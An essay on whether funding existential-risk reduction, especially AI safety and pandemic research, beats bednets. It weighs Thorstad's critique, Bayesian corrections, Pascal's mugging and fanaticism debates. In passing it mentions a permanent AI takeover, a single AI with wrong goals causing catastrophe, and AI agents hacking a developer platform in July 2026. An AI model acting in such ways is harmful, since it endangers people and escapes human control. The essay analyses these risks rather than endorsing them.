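*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (2025), by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, argues that the stakes are astronomical unless the chance of ever bringing existential risk close to zero is itself near zero. The post adds that even if Thorstad's reasoning made lowering this century's risk a hundred times less valuable, it would still "easily" beat short-term work. This second claim depends on a starting estimate of the future vastly larger than 100 trillion lives. On the restricted estimate with cautious costs, dividing the value of AI work by 100 leaves it 40 times as good as bednets, and dividing it by 2,000, as constant 20%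 risk implies, leaves it only twice as good.

Thorstad replied in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025) that critics can't simply assign the hypothesis 1% and move on. The version that produces very large values combines several claims:

- Existential risk this century is as high as 10% to 20%.
- It will fall dramatically within a few centuries.
- It will fall by perhaps four or five orders of magnitude.
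- It will then stay low, without exception, for a million years or longer.

He says it isn't obvious that this combination has a probability near 1%, or even near one in 100,000. There are countless detailed stories about the distant future, and since they can't all be true, most must be very unlikely. He compares the time of perils to a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols. A donor who applies a small discount for each doubtful premise has to multiply those discounts together, which can eliminate even a very large initial advantage.

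Thorstad is right that the number needs an argument. But David Mathers, a commenter on his post, points out that the comparison with carols is weak. People generally don't want humanity to die, so they have a lasting reason to aim for safety, but nobody has a similar reason to aim for endless carols. Longtermists also offer separate evidence for the first claim, that the risk is high now. If a donor accepts that claim and gives each of the other three a 20% chance, assuming the ones before it are true, the chance that all three are true is 0.8%. At 10% each, it is 0.1%. To reach one in a quadrillion, the donor would have to give each a chance of one in 100,000, which takes a lot of confidence on a subject with so little evidence.

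Chappell complained in the same discussion that Thorstad's earlier paper treated the hypothesis as if it were enough to show that it was "probably false". Thorstad answered that he leaves probabilities out of academic papers because his arguments don't establish any particular number, and readers can supply their own. Neither has given an estimate that the other has reason to accept.

### Whether AI could end the danger

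Bostrom has suggested that advanced AI could end the time of perils, for example by putting civilization under the control of a single entity that can manage every other risk. *High risk, low reward* sets this possibility aside, and Thorstad says only that the question is too difficult to settle in one paper. Chappell thinks Thorstad underrates the possibility that superintelligent AI would make the world much safer.

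If transformative AI arrived within a few years, as Coefficient Giving thinks it may, and ended the danger, the perilous period would last less than a century. The highest figures in Thorstad's table would then apply, which would help the longtermist's case.

AI might also help explain why safety would last, since a system that protected humanity could be as permanent as the hostile one Greaves and MacAskill describe. Someone who thinks an AI takeover would be permanent therefore can't easily dismiss permanent safety as far-fetched. But AI could also speed up the invention of new weapons, and several competing systems might leave the world no safer than before. A single system powerful enough to prevent every catastrophe could cause one itself if its goals were wrong.

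Even if AI does end the danger, that doesn't by itself favor AI safety over biosecurity. Humanity has to survive until the safe period begins, so preventing a pandemic that would cause extinction before then protects the same future.

### What happens to the split

The table below compares an additional dollar spent on existential risk with a dollar spent on bednets at $4,000 per life. It assumes the future holds ten billion lives per century for at most 10,000 centuries. The cautious AI column uses Greaves and MacAskill's figure of $10 billion per basis point of risk reduction, and the higher-risk column uses the $100 million per basis point that follows from a 10% AI risk. Both columns divide the result by 25 to allow for growth in AI safety spending, as earlier. The pandemic column uses Open Philanthropy's last-dollar estimate of $20 billion per basis point, which needs no such adjustment.

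| Existential risk after this century | AI, cautious estimate | AI, higher-risk estimate | Pandemic research |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 160 | 16,000 | 2,000 |
| 0.01% per century | 100 | 10,000 | 1,300 |
| 1% per century | 1.6 | 160 | 20 |
| 99% credence in 20%, 1% credence in 0.01% | 1.1 | 110 | 14 |
| 20% per century | 0.08 | 8 | 1 |

A constant 20% risk can change how a donor should split money between AI and bednets. Suppose a funder is the only donor to both fields, currently gives them equal amounts, and both follow Karnofsky's curve. On the cautious estimate, AI's ideal share is only about 3%, and pandemic research does no more good than bednets. A donor who accepts these numbers has no reason to give nearly everything to existential risk.

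But that combination of beliefs is unusual. People who put existential risk near 20% this century generally think much of it comes from AI, whereas the cautious estimate assumes an AI risk of only 0.1%. If AI risk is instead 10%, and $1 billion would still have removed a hundredth of it when the field was small, the ideal share of funding for AI risk is about 95%, even if the danger never passes. So a pessimist can accept Thorstad's argument and still heavily favor funding work on AI risk. The weakest assumption in that case is how much risk the money removes.

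In *David Thorstad*, a 2025 podcast episode, Thorstad told Pierson and Gibert that he doesn't think existential risk is very high. Low risk makes the future longer, so removing each basis point of risk is more valuable, but it also leaves fewer basis points to remove, and each probably costs more to remove. He also said that after his corrections, preventing malaria might do more good than reducing existential risk.

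A 1% credence in lasting safety restores a strong case for reducing existential risk, though not always through AI work. At that credence, the cautious estimate implies that the next dollar spent on AI does about as much good as a dollar spent on bednets, while a dollar spent on pandemic research does 14 times as much. If pandemic research could absorb the whole fortune as cost-effectively as estimated, a donor maximizing expected value on those figures would give it nearly everything. Its advantage over bednets would fall below two to one only if the donor's credence in lasting safety were below about 0.08%.

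## Whether very large estimates should be believed less

Doubt does little to weaken the argument from astronomical stakes. A donor who sees only a 1% chance that reducing existential risk does 10,000 times as much good as health work should still expect it to do 100 times as much. Karnofsky noted in 2016 that some people reason this way and would focus on the far future even if the case for doing so were more than 99% likely to be misguided. It seems that nothing could realistically change their minds.

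A fixed discount also becomes less effective as the claims grow. If the claimed advantage rises to a factor of a million, the same 1% credence still leaves an advantage of a factor of 10,000. A donor can resist the conclusion only if their credence falls at least as fast as the claimed stakes rise. One argument that it should fall this fast is based on the errors in rough estimates, and another on how rarely anyone can affect so many people.

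### Correcting for error

Karnofsky made the argument from error in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He compares a new restaurant whose three online reviews average 5 stars with an older one whose 200 reviews average 4.75. The older one is the safer choice, because three reviews are weak evidence. BeerAdvocate, a beer-rating site, corrects for this by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer, all at the site's average score of 3.66. With the same correction, the new restaurant's score falls to 3.97 and the older one's only to 4.70.

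The blogger Steven Kaas applies the idea to a charity in *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* (2013), an essay paid for by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI risk. The charity wants to develop an invention that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being worth 100 units, a 50% chance of being worth 1, and is otherwise worth nothing, so its expected value is 0.51. An analyst who studies the invention finds its true value half the time and otherwise picks one of the three values at random. If the analyst reports a value of 100, the expected value rises only to 0.54, because the report is still far more likely to be wrong than right.

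Choosing among many options makes the problem worse. Luke Muehlhauser explains in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* that a donor who always picks the option with the highest estimate will usually be disappointed, even if the estimates are unbiased. If ten projects are all worthless and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will be about 1.5 on average.

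To calculate the correction, a donor needs a prior, which is what they believed about the value of such projects before seeing the estimate. Suppose the prior is a bell curve with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, and the estimate *X* has a bell-shaped error with standard deviation *e*. The corrected value is

(*m*/*s*² + *X*/*e*²) / (1/*s*² + 1/*e*²).

This is an average of the prior and the estimate that gives more weight to whichever is more precise. Karnofsky sets *m* to 0 and *s* to 1, and considers an estimate so rough that its error is as large as the estimate itself. The true value could then easily be zero or twice *X*. With *e* equal to *X*, the formula becomes

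*X*/(1 + *X*²).

An estimate of 1,000 shrinks to about 0.001, and an estimate of a million to about a millionth. Above 1, the larger the estimate, the less the donor should expect. A donor who instead assumed a 99.99% chance that an estimate of *X* was worthless would expect *X*/10,000, which still grows with *X*.

### How rare are exceptional opportunities?

This result depends on the shape of the prior. If the prior is a bell curve, extreme values are almost impossible. With Karnofsky's numbers, a true value of 10 is about 10²² times less likely than a true value of 0.

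Carl Shulman, whom Kaas quotes, objects that charities differ enormously. Vaccinating people in poor countries appears to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical spending in rich ones. Yet if charities' cost-effectiveness followed a bell curve, the chance of a charity being even seven standard deviations above the median would be one in hundreds of billions. A donor with this prior would have to dismiss much of the evidence behind GiveWell's recommendations.

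The prior also has an odd implication for humanity's future, raised in a discussion of Karnofsky's follow-up essay, *Maximizing Cost-Effectiveness via Critical Inquiry*. If humanity could have a long and prosperous future, some ways of averting catastrophes, such as tracking asteroids, must do a huge amount of good per dollar. Someone almost certain that no charity can do so much good would have to conclude that humanity has no such future, which is a strange thing to infer from a general view about charities.

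A log-normal prior fits large differences better. It applies the bell curve to the number's order of magnitude, so ten times the typical value is as likely as a tenth of it. If the prior and the estimate are equally uncertain, the corrected order of magnitude is halfway between the typical value's and the estimate's. For a typical value of 1 and an estimate of 1,000, or 10³, the result is 10^1.5, or about 32. The table shows how much the choice of prior matters.

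| Estimated advantage | Bell-curve prior, error as large as the estimate | Log-normal prior, error equal to the prior's spread | Log-normal prior, error three times the prior's spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 32 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 100 | 2.5 |
| 1 million | 0.000001 | 1,000 | 4 |

The log-normal columns show medians. Someone maximizing expected value needs the mean, which is higher because a few very large values pull it up. If the prior's standard deviation is a factor of ten, the mean for an estimate of 1,000 is about 120. But under the same prior, an option that nobody has studied has a mean of 14, which seems too high. Karnofsky (2014), in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, used medians for a similar reason, saying that distributions with very fat tails produce unrealistically high means. He expected his general points to hold for means too,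 but did not construct a realistic example.

Dickens (2025), in *Charity Cost-Effectiveness Really Does Follow a Power Law*, found that cost-effectiveness estimates for 93 global health programs fit a power law, although a log-normal curve, on which extreme values are less common, might fit too. His simulations suggested that errors in the estimates exaggerate the extremes somewhat. The estimates are good evidence against a bell curve for health programs, but they don't show how widely the value of work on existential risk varies.

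In the debate over his essay, Karnofsky said the crucial question was whether the chance of having an impact of at least *X* falls faster than *X* rises. Kaas replied that even if it does, ordinary evidence may be enough to make up the difference. Under one of Kaas's power laws, one project in a thousand saves at least 1,000 lives per $1 million, and one in a million saves at least 100,000. The larger claim is a thousand times less likely but involves a hundred times as many lives, so it needs only ten times as much evidence to matter equally. A donor could also rule out most of the million projects at a glance.

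Dividing the money about evenly would be justified only if the estimate's error were very large. On Karnofsky's returns curve, a 60/40 split is ideal if one cause is 1.3 times as good as the other. To shrink a 10,000-fold advantage to 1.3-fold at the median, the estimate's error has to be nearly six times the prior's spread. If that spread is a factor of ten, the estimate could easily be several hundred thousand times too high or too low. That much error might be realistic for estimates that include settling the galaxy, but it seems too pessimistic for those that assume humanity stays on Earth.

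A donor can also apply the correction twice by mistake. Adam Salisbury, a researcher at GiveWell, says GiveWell mostly deals with the optimizer's curse by adjusting key inputs skeptically, so its health estimates are already lower. Greaves and MacAskill also deliberately chose low inputs for AI. Toby Ord, commenting on GiveWell's post, agreed that estimates need correcting but pointed out that this is part of calculating expected value properly, so it gives a donor no reason to stop maximizing expected value.

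### A penalty for unusual influence

Another way to make credence fall as the stakes rise comes from a puzzle called Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for $5 and promises to use magical powers to save an unimaginably large number of people. The promise is almost certainly false, but the stranger can keep raising the number until the expected benefit seems to justify paying.

In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer on AI risk who named the puzzle, discusses a solution from the economist Robin Hanson. Only a few people can be in a position to decide the fate of *N* others, so before seeing any evidence, a person should put the chance of being one of them at roughly 1/*N*. Multiplying this chance by *N* lives cancels the size of the promise, so only better evidence can strengthen the case, not a bigger number.

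Yudkowsky worries that someone with this prior could ignore overwhelming evidence. In his example, a physicist finds simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the data. The equations also imply that our descendants could create a googolplex of people (1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros). People alive today could then affect a googolplex of lives, which is almost impossible under this prior. No amount of evidence that a human brain can take in would overcome those odds, so someone with this prior would have to reject the equations.

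A person could still act on strong evidence while thinking the claim absurdly unlikely. If the stranger opened a portal in the sky, and this was a billion times more likely if the story were true than if it were false, giving the $5 would save about a billion lives in expectation. Yudkowsky found this reasoning "a bit suspicious", but knew of no better solution than combining Hanson's penalty with one for complicated hypotheses.

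He did not think the penalty defeats the case for reducing existential risk. If the reachable universe could support 10⁸⁰ centuries of life and about 100 billion humans have ever lived, the prior chance of being in a position like ours is around 1 in 10⁶⁸. Overcoming those odds takes evidence equivalent to about 226 fair coin flips, and he argued that looking around a room on Earth provides more than enough. If there are only 100 trillion future people, the prior chance is about 1 in 1,000.

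This reply doesn't show that the future is long, because a person living near the end of a short human history would see the same room. On Hanson's reasoning, finding oneself this early is about 1,000 times less likely if 100 trillion people are still to come than if humanity is about to end, and that cancels most of the extra stakes. Whether people should reason from their own place in history like this is disputed. Kaas notes that being unsure about it brings the original problem back. A donor who is only 90% confident that the penalty is correct still keeps about a tenth of the expected benefit.

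The case for AI safety also differs from the mugger's promise. Yudkowsky complains that people use "Pascal's mugging" for any appeal with high stakes, even if the probability isn't low. Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) likewise says that people concerned about AI risk rarely rely on tiny probabilities. Many of them think the chance of catastrophe is several percent, though one donor would change that chance by far less.

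### Cluster thinking

In practice, Karnofsky's approach was less formal. In GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), he distinguishes two ways to make a decision. Sequence thinking puts everything into one model and accepts the result. Cluster thinking considers several models separately and limits how much an uncertain one can affect the decision, however large its numbers. Under cluster thinking, an uncertain argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising as global poverty gets no more weight than an uncertain argument that it is 10 times as promising.

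His example compares a charity that vaccinates children with one that does research to make space colonization more likely. A sequence thinker might cut the estimate for the space charity by 95% for speculation, 75% for organizational problems, 80% for expert opinion and 95% for the poor record of similar charities. Together these cuts leave 1/8,000 of the original estimate, but if that estimate was large enough, the space charity still wins. A cluster thinker treats the calculation as one point in the space charity's favor, but chooses the vaccine charity because expert opinion and track records favor it.

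Karnofsky gives several reasons to expect better decisions this way. In a long chain of reasoning, one badly wrong number can ruin the answer. Good forecasting systems often combine several models and don't let an outlier dominate. And a drunk person who finds a clever argument for jumping from a height should distrust it, however large the benefit seems, because they would be using the same impaired judgment to decide how much to discount for error.

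He also warns against a common mistake about humility. A person unsure whether a donation will save 10⁵⁰ lives might refuse to put the chance below one in a million, because that would seem overconfident. But then the donation saves at least 10⁴⁴ lives in expectation, so being confused about the claim has made the person nearly certain that the donation is hugely valuable. And no one can consistently give a one in a million chance to each of more than a million incompatible claims. Credence in some large claims therefore has to be very low, but it doesn't follow that credence must fall as fast as the stakes rise.

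Karnofsky's formal version of cluster thinking also weights each model's answer by its precision. If the models' errors follow bell curves, a very uncertain estimate has almost no effect, as in his 2011 calculation. If the errors follow other distributions, it can still have a large effect, so the formal version doesn't settle how thick the tails should be.

Relying on judgment doesn't avoid the optimizer's curse either. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) points out that a donor comparing options informally is still uncertain, possibly biased and looking for the best one.

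### The "same ballpark" judgment

In 2016 Karnofsky held that the plausible worldviews had roughly similar expected value, and he linked this view to something like cluster thinking. The link is weaker than it looks, because by his own account cluster thinking often produces a decision without settling what anything is worth. A funder who uses it might decide not to base the whole budget on one calculation, but this doesn't make the expected values similar. Without further support, the judgment that they are similar mostly restates the conclusion that the funder should diversify.

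The record of similar claims could support believing very large estimates less. In a comment Kaas quotes, Karnofsky says that rough calculations could have predicted enormous value for many past actions, and that few of them worked out. That is a good reason for skepticism, but it takes a great many failures to justify an extremely low credence. Someone who starts with no idea how often such claims succeed, and then sees 100 fail in a row, should give the next one about a 1% chance. They would have to see about 4,000 fail in a row to lower that to 1 in 4,000, the level at which a 4,000-fold advantage disappears. Claims based on careful estimates are also more likely to succeed than the average grand claim.

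Karnofsky also suggests that people who know little about a field should assume that others have already taken its best opportunities. But few donors were looking for ways to reduce AI risk in 2016, so good opportunities could easily have gone unfunded. He also accepts that this assumption matters less for people who know the field well, as his own staff increasingly did.

Health work might also improve the far future, which would bring the worldviews closer together without requiring a tiny credence in large stakes. Kaas tests one version, in which saving lives speeds up economic growth and so brings space settlement forward. He supposes that a country of 100 million people changes the date by a month. If a life costs $1,000 to save, spending $1 billion on saving lives is then worth as much as lowering extinction risk by about one in trillions. Greaves and MacAskill's cautious estimate for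 $1 billion of AI work is a reduction of one in 100,000, which is millions of times larger. Growth could also make humanity safer or less safe, but nobody has shown that saving lives is a comparably good way to reduce the risk.

### Better evidence about AI

Karnofsky did not intend limits on uncertain arguments to be permanent. He wrote in 2014 that people could change his mind by making an argument less uncertain, but not just by showing that he had found no flaw in it. He also admitted giving too little weight to some arguments, including those about the worst global catastrophic risks, because he hadn't realized how much research was behind them.

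By that standard, the case for AI risk deserves more weight than it did in 2016. AI systems are far more capable, surveys have recorded what researchers expect, and in July 2026 AI agents hacked a major developer platform. These developments are evidence about whether AI is dangerous, but they are much weaker evidence about how much another $1 billion would lower the risk, and almost no evidence about how many people will live in the future.

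Suppose a donor estimates that AI work is 10,000 times as good as health work, and has a log-normal prior with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. The estimate has errors of one order of magnitude for the size of the risk, one and a half for the effect of money, and two for the size of the future. If these errors are independent, the corrected median is that AI work is about 3 times as good. If the estimate stayed at 10,000, learning the exact size of the risk would raise the median only to 3.6, while learning the effect of money would raise it to 4.6 and learning the size of the future would raise it to nearly 9. New evidence can also change the estimate itself. For example, a risk of 10% instead of 0.1% would make the estimate 100 times as large.

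A donor could therefore accept the evidence about AI and still doubt the estimates for the far future. If the risk is 10% and returns have fallen 25-fold since the field was small, AI work saves people alive today for about $3,100 each, which is not an extreme estimate compared with $4,000 for bednets. If the two causes had equal budgets, a donor who wanted to save as many people alive today as possible would divide the money roughly 60/40 in favor of AI work.

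That split lasts only if the donor's credence in the far-future argument is extremely low. If there will be 100 trillion future people, that is about 12,500 for every person alive today. Even a 1 in 12,500 credence that the money protects their lives and that those lives count fully would then double the value of AI work. Kaas imagines a magic coin that always lands heads if astronomical stakes are real and preventable, and is otherwise fair. A donor who starts with a credence of 1 in 12,500 should still think the claim more likely false than true after 13 heads in a row.

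## Tiny chances of enormous value: the fanaticism objection

A donor can accept every estimate so far and still refuse to act on them. If a 1 in 12,500 credence in the far-future argument can double the value of AI work, a much smaller credence in a much larger future could decide where the whole budget goes. Many people think something has gone wrong when such unlikely outcomes determine a decision, so they reject the premise that a donor should always choose the option with the highest expected value.

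The view they object to is fanaticism. As Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, defines it, fanaticism holds that for any finite value *v*, however great, and any probability *p* above zero, however small, there is some finite value *V* such that

a chance *p* of *V* is better than *v* for certain.

Anyone who maximizes expected value and thinks value has no upper limit has to accept this, because *V* can always exceed *v*/*p*. A one in a trillion chance of securing a billion billion lives, Greaves and MacAskill's low estimate for the future, has an expected value of a million lives. A maximizer would let 900,000 people die to take that chance, even though it would almost certainly fail.

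The stranger in Pascal's mugging exploits the same reasoning. *Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky 2007) points out that a short description can specify an enormous number. In Knuth's arrow notation, 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents about 7.6 trillion threes high. Each extra arrow barely complicates the stranger's story, so the promise can grow much faster than the listener's doubts. Bostrom later turned the puzzle into a dialogue, and *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022) continues it. In it, Pascal has handed his wallet to a man who claimed magical powers and offered him 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life. If Pascal saw even a one in a quadrillion chance that the offer was real, he gained 1,000 happy days in expectation by handing over the wallet.

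### Fifty thousand good trades

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) uses a story to show that rejecting fanaticism is harder than it looks. A dying person receives a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one that gives 10 years with probability 99.9%, which seems an excellent trade. He then offers 100 years at 99.8%, then 1,000 years at 99.7%. Each trade multiplies the number of years by 10 and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, the person dies that same night, holding a ticket that had less than one chance in 10²¹ of giving 10^50,000 happy years.

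In Beckstead and Thomas's terms, someone who thinks the last ticket is better than the first is reckless, and recklessness is nearly the same as fanaticism. Someone who refuses a trade along the way is timid, and must accept that at some point no finite payoff, however large, could make up for a slight cut in probability. The only other response is to accept that every trade is an improvement but deny that the last ticket is better than the first, which means "better than" is not transitive. Someone who held this view and preferred the first ticket to the last would pay to swap the last for the first and then start trading again.

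Timidity is especially hard to accept when the payoff is other people's lives. Suppose a plan has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people. An engineer redesigns it to save 10,000 when it works, except that in one of every hundred successes it saves only 999. The new plan is surely better. The engineer keeps redesigning it, each time multiplying the main payoff by 10 and saving one fewer person in the rare bad case. After 1,000 redesigns, the plan has a 9.9% chance of saving an astronomical number of people and otherwise saves nobody. If each redesign was an improvement, the final plan must be better than the original. A timid theory could deny that, even though the chance of success has fallen only from 10% to 9.9%.

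### Wilkinson's case for accepting fanaticism

Wilkinson thinks fanaticism is less absurd than the alternatives. People's intuitions about small probabilities are poor, so a strong feeling against fanaticism is weak evidence. In one study that Wilkinson cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

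One of Wilkinson's arguments concerns scale. Suppose a donor thinks that a one in a million chance of saving any number of people is never better than saving 1,000 people for certain. The donor might still think that the same chance of saving enough people is better than saving one person for certain. Then multiplying the number of people in both options by 1,000 changes the ranking, which seems odd if each life matters as much as any other.

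The donor could avoid this by saying that the gamble is never better than a certain good, however small that good is. But then the devil's trades are a problem again, because somewhere between one in a million and certainty there must be two almost identical probabilities such that a trivial benefit at the higher one is at least as good as any benefit, however large, at the lower one.

Another argument uses stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach some of them. A ticket that pays $2 if a coin lands tails dominates one that pays $1 if it lands heads, even though the second pays more when the coin lands heads. Almost every decision theory implies that people should reject dominated options.

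Wilkinson applies this to a donor who is unsure how much happiness there was in the ancient Indus Valley. The donor can't change that happiness, but it counts toward the total value of the world. For some probability distributions, adding this uncertain value to both options can make a long shot dominate a safe option, even for a donor who would otherwise refuse the long shot. Yet the donor knows that years of archaeology would remove the uncertainty and restore the original ranking, whatever the archaeologists found. Someone who rejects fanaticism therefore has to make a choice they know they would no longer endorse if they learned more. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism.

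### Russell's reply

Beckstead and Thomas argued that timid theories let distant, unaffected events change which option is best. The natural principle behind this complaint is that anything two options have in common, such as the number of happy people in another galaxy, should not affect their ranking. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, replies that fanatics violate such principles too.

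But this principle leads to a contradiction in some gambles with infinitely many outcomes. Lottery A creates two happy lives with probability 1/2, four with probability 1/4, eight with probability 1/8, and so on. Lotteries B and C have the same probabilities but always create one life fewer, so A is better than either. It should then be better to run A both here and in a distant galaxy than to run B here and C there. Russell uses an extra coin toss to link the lotteries:

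| Extra coin | A | B | C | B and C together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | *n* | 1 | 2*n* − 1 | 2*n* |
| Tails | *n* | 2*n* − 1 | 1 | 2*n* |

B and C still have the right probabilities, but together they always create exactly as many lives as two copies of A. If only the number of lives matters, running A in both places can't be better than running B and C. The principle might still hold for gambles with finitely many outcomes, which would be enough to support fanaticism. Russell sees no obvious reason to accept the limited version without the full one.

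The archaeology argument has a similar weakness. Fanaticism implies that some gambles are better than every one of their own possible outcomes. If two such gambles are independent and the second is slightly better than the first, a fanatic should prefer the second. But once they learned the second gamble's outcome, whatever it was, they would rather have the first. So fanatics also make choices that they know they would not endorse if they learned more.

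Russell concludes that every consistent view is very strange, not that fanaticism is false. Wilkinson's arguments therefore make fanaticism harder to dismiss, but they give a funder little reason to rely on it.

Relying on it would also mean that the size of humanity's finite future hardly matters. Beckstead and Thomas show that, with very weak further assumptions, reckless people must prefer any chance of an infinite payoff to any finite good. In their example, our descendants are nearly certain that infinite value is impossible, but keep spending almost everything on the search for it when they could build a utopia. A donor today might avoid such odd choices, because helping civilization survive and flourish may also be the best way to reach infinite value. But the main reason to prevent an AI disaster would then be a remote chance of infinite value, and the trillions of people who might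 otherwise live would count for little.

### A ceiling on value

The simplest way to be timid is to cap how good an outcome can be, or the utility a donor assigns to it. If utility levels off as the number of lives grows, the devil's later tickets are worth hardly more than his earlier ones, and the mugger gains nothing by adding another arrow.

Beckstead and Thomas describe a drawback of this limit. Suppose the value of ten billion happy years is very close to the limit, and a person must choose between two bets on a fair coin. The first gives ten billion happy years for heads and an hour of misery for tails. The second gives 10⁸⁰ happy years for heads and an hour and one second of misery for tails. Under the limit, the person may have to choose the first bet to avoid the extra second of misery, even though neither outcome is unlikely.

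A limit on the value of the whole world also makes history matter in odd ways. Suppose historians in a utopia are almost sure that life was always wonderful. If they are right, the world is already close to the limit, so helping everyone alive adds almost nothing. It could then be better to help only a few people, and only if the historians are wrong.

The higher a limit on value is set, the less it weakens the case for reducing existential risk. Spending $1 billion on bednets saves about 250,000 lives. Spent on pandemic research, at $20 billion per basis point of risk reduction, the same money has a 5 in a million chance of averting an existential catastrophe, so it does more good if averting one is worth more than 50 billion lives. If a donor counts lives equally up to a trillion and ignores any beyond that, pandemic research is 20 times as good as bednets, compared with 2,000 times on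 the restricted estimate without the limit. Utility that leveled off gradually would lower the figure further, but only a fairly low limit would put bednets ahead. About 100 billion people have already lived, so if the limit applied to the value of all history, one that low might make saving children from malaria nearly worthless too.

A donor might instead adopt a theory of value on which numbers matter less. Average utilitarianism ranks worlds by their average wellbeing, so doubling the wellbeing of ten billion people can be better than adding any number of moderately happy people. But Tarsney and Thomas (2020) prove in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* that numbers matter more on this view when a large population exists whatever the donor does. Adding a person then improves the world roughly in proportion to how far their wellbeing exceeds that population's average. Tarsney and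 Thomas argue that past people and animals alone are numerous enough to make preventing extinction substantially more important, even on the average view.

### Ignoring small probabilities

Another way to avoid fanaticism is to ignore any outcome whose probability falls below a threshold. In 1777, the naturalist Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon proposed 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, which such men did not worry about. The philosopher Bradley Monton has suggested about 1 in 2 quadrillion. These thresholds differ by a factor of 200 billion, so there seems to be little agreement about how to choose one.

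Monton's defense, as Wilkinson presents it, is that maximizing expected value works well over a long enough series of gambles, but nobody lives long enough for extreme long shots to pay off. Wilkinson replies that many people make moral decisions, so their gambles can average out even if one person's do not. This reply works better for health than for existential risk. Thousands of independent health programs will together produce close to their expected benefit, but grants against extinction are all bets on the same outcome, humanity's survival.

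Thresholds also have the technical problem that an outcome can fall below the threshold just because someone describes it in more detail. Ten more years of happy life may be quite likely, but each exact way of spending those years is extremely unlikely. Beckstead and Thomas's repair is to ignore only the best and worst extremes of the range of outcomes, except to break ties.

The repaired rule still produces strange choices near the threshold. If the threshold is 1 in 100,000, creating 10⁸⁰ good lives with a probability just below it is no better than creating one with a probability just above it. The rule also still favors some long shots, because a 1.1 in 100,000 chance of a large enough payoff outweighs any certain good.

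### Tarsney's alternative

In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2019) tries to separate ordinary gambles from extreme ones without setting a threshold. The paper's theory permits any option that no other option stochastically dominates. This sounds far too permissive because, if nothing else is uncertain, a person may choose a 51% chance of saving 10 lives over a 50% chance of saving 1,000.

The theory becomes much stricter for someone who cares about the total value of the world and is very unsure what that total is. Consider a gamble with equal chances of saving two lives and losing one. For any target total, saving two lives lifts the world to the target if it would otherwise fall up to two lives short, and losing one drops it below the target if it would otherwise be less than one life above. When nearby totals are about equally likely, the gamble is about twice as likely to lift the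 world to the target as to drop it below. If extreme totals are not too improbable, lifting is more likely than dropping whatever the target, so the gamble dominates doing nothing.

Even modest uncertainty has this effect. Suppose the donor is 95% sure that the background total lies within a range 1,000 lives wide. Suppose also that an option causes one death with probability 50%, saves two lives with probability *p*, and otherwise changes nothing. The option has positive expected value if *p* is above 25%, and it dominates doing nothing if *p* is above about 25.2%.

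If the good outcome becomes less likely and proportionately larger, the expected value stays the same, but the gamble eventually stops dominating. Tarsney's theory then permits the donor to accept or decline it, and so permits Pascal to keep his wallet or hand it over.

According to Wilkinson, Tarsney argues that we are uncertain enough about the universe to make many gambles obligatory at probabilities down to one in a billion, and probably lower. If reducing existential risk by one basis point costs $20 billion, a one in a billion chance of averting an existential catastrophe costs about $200,000. Most large grants are well over $200,000, so under this theory a funder may have little room to refuse them. The exact probability limit depends on the stakes and the donor's uncertainty. Wilkinson would object that uncertainty about distant galaxies should not affect how anyone gives.

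### Whether the case for AI safety is fanatical

Critics sometimes treat work on AI risk as a case of Pascal's mugging. The risk itself may be several percent or more, but the chance that a particular donation prevents the catastrophe is much smaller.

A small chance of making the difference doesn't by itself make a choice fanatical. The Effective Altruism Forum entry *Pascal's mugging* compares reducing existential risk to voting. Suppose a voter has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding an election, and electing the better candidate would be worth $1,000 to each of 300 million citizens. The vote then has an expected value of $30,000 to the country, and few people would call casting it fanatical.

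The comparison with safety regulation is less exact. A rule that lowers the risk of death by one in a million for each of 100 million drivers will almost certainly save about 100 lives. Spending on AI risk offers no such near-certainty, because a catastrophe would strike everyone or no one. Asteroid detection is a closer comparison. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, NASA's $71 million survey had only about a 1 in 3 billion chance of preventing extinction, though it also guarded against smaller impacts, so extinction was not the only reason to fund it.

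Greaves and MacAskill consider fanaticism one of the strongest objections to strong longtermism, according to a forum post summarizing Wilkinson's paper. They mainly reply that the probabilities are not extreme enough for the objection to apply, at least for society as a whole. Wearing a seat belt to reduce a one-in-a-million risk of death is not fanatical, and they put the chance that $1 billion for AI safety would avert a catastrophe at 1 in 100,000 or higher. They also cite Wilkinson's work and suggest that perhaps people should be fanatical on balance.

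If returns have fallen 25-fold since that estimate, the next $1 billion has only a 1 in 2.5 million chance of averting a catastrophe on the same cautious assumptions, less than half the seat-belt risk. If the AI risk is 10%, the chance is 1 in 25,000. The table gives the chance for different sums, assuming returns fall no further.

| Money spent | AI work, 10% risk | Pandemic research | AI work, 0.1% risk |
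|---|---|---|---|
| One grant of $10 million | 1 in 2.5 million | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 250 million |
| $1 billion, about one year of Coefficient Giving's AI budget | 1 in 25,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| $40 billion from all funders over many years | 1 in 625 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 62,500 |

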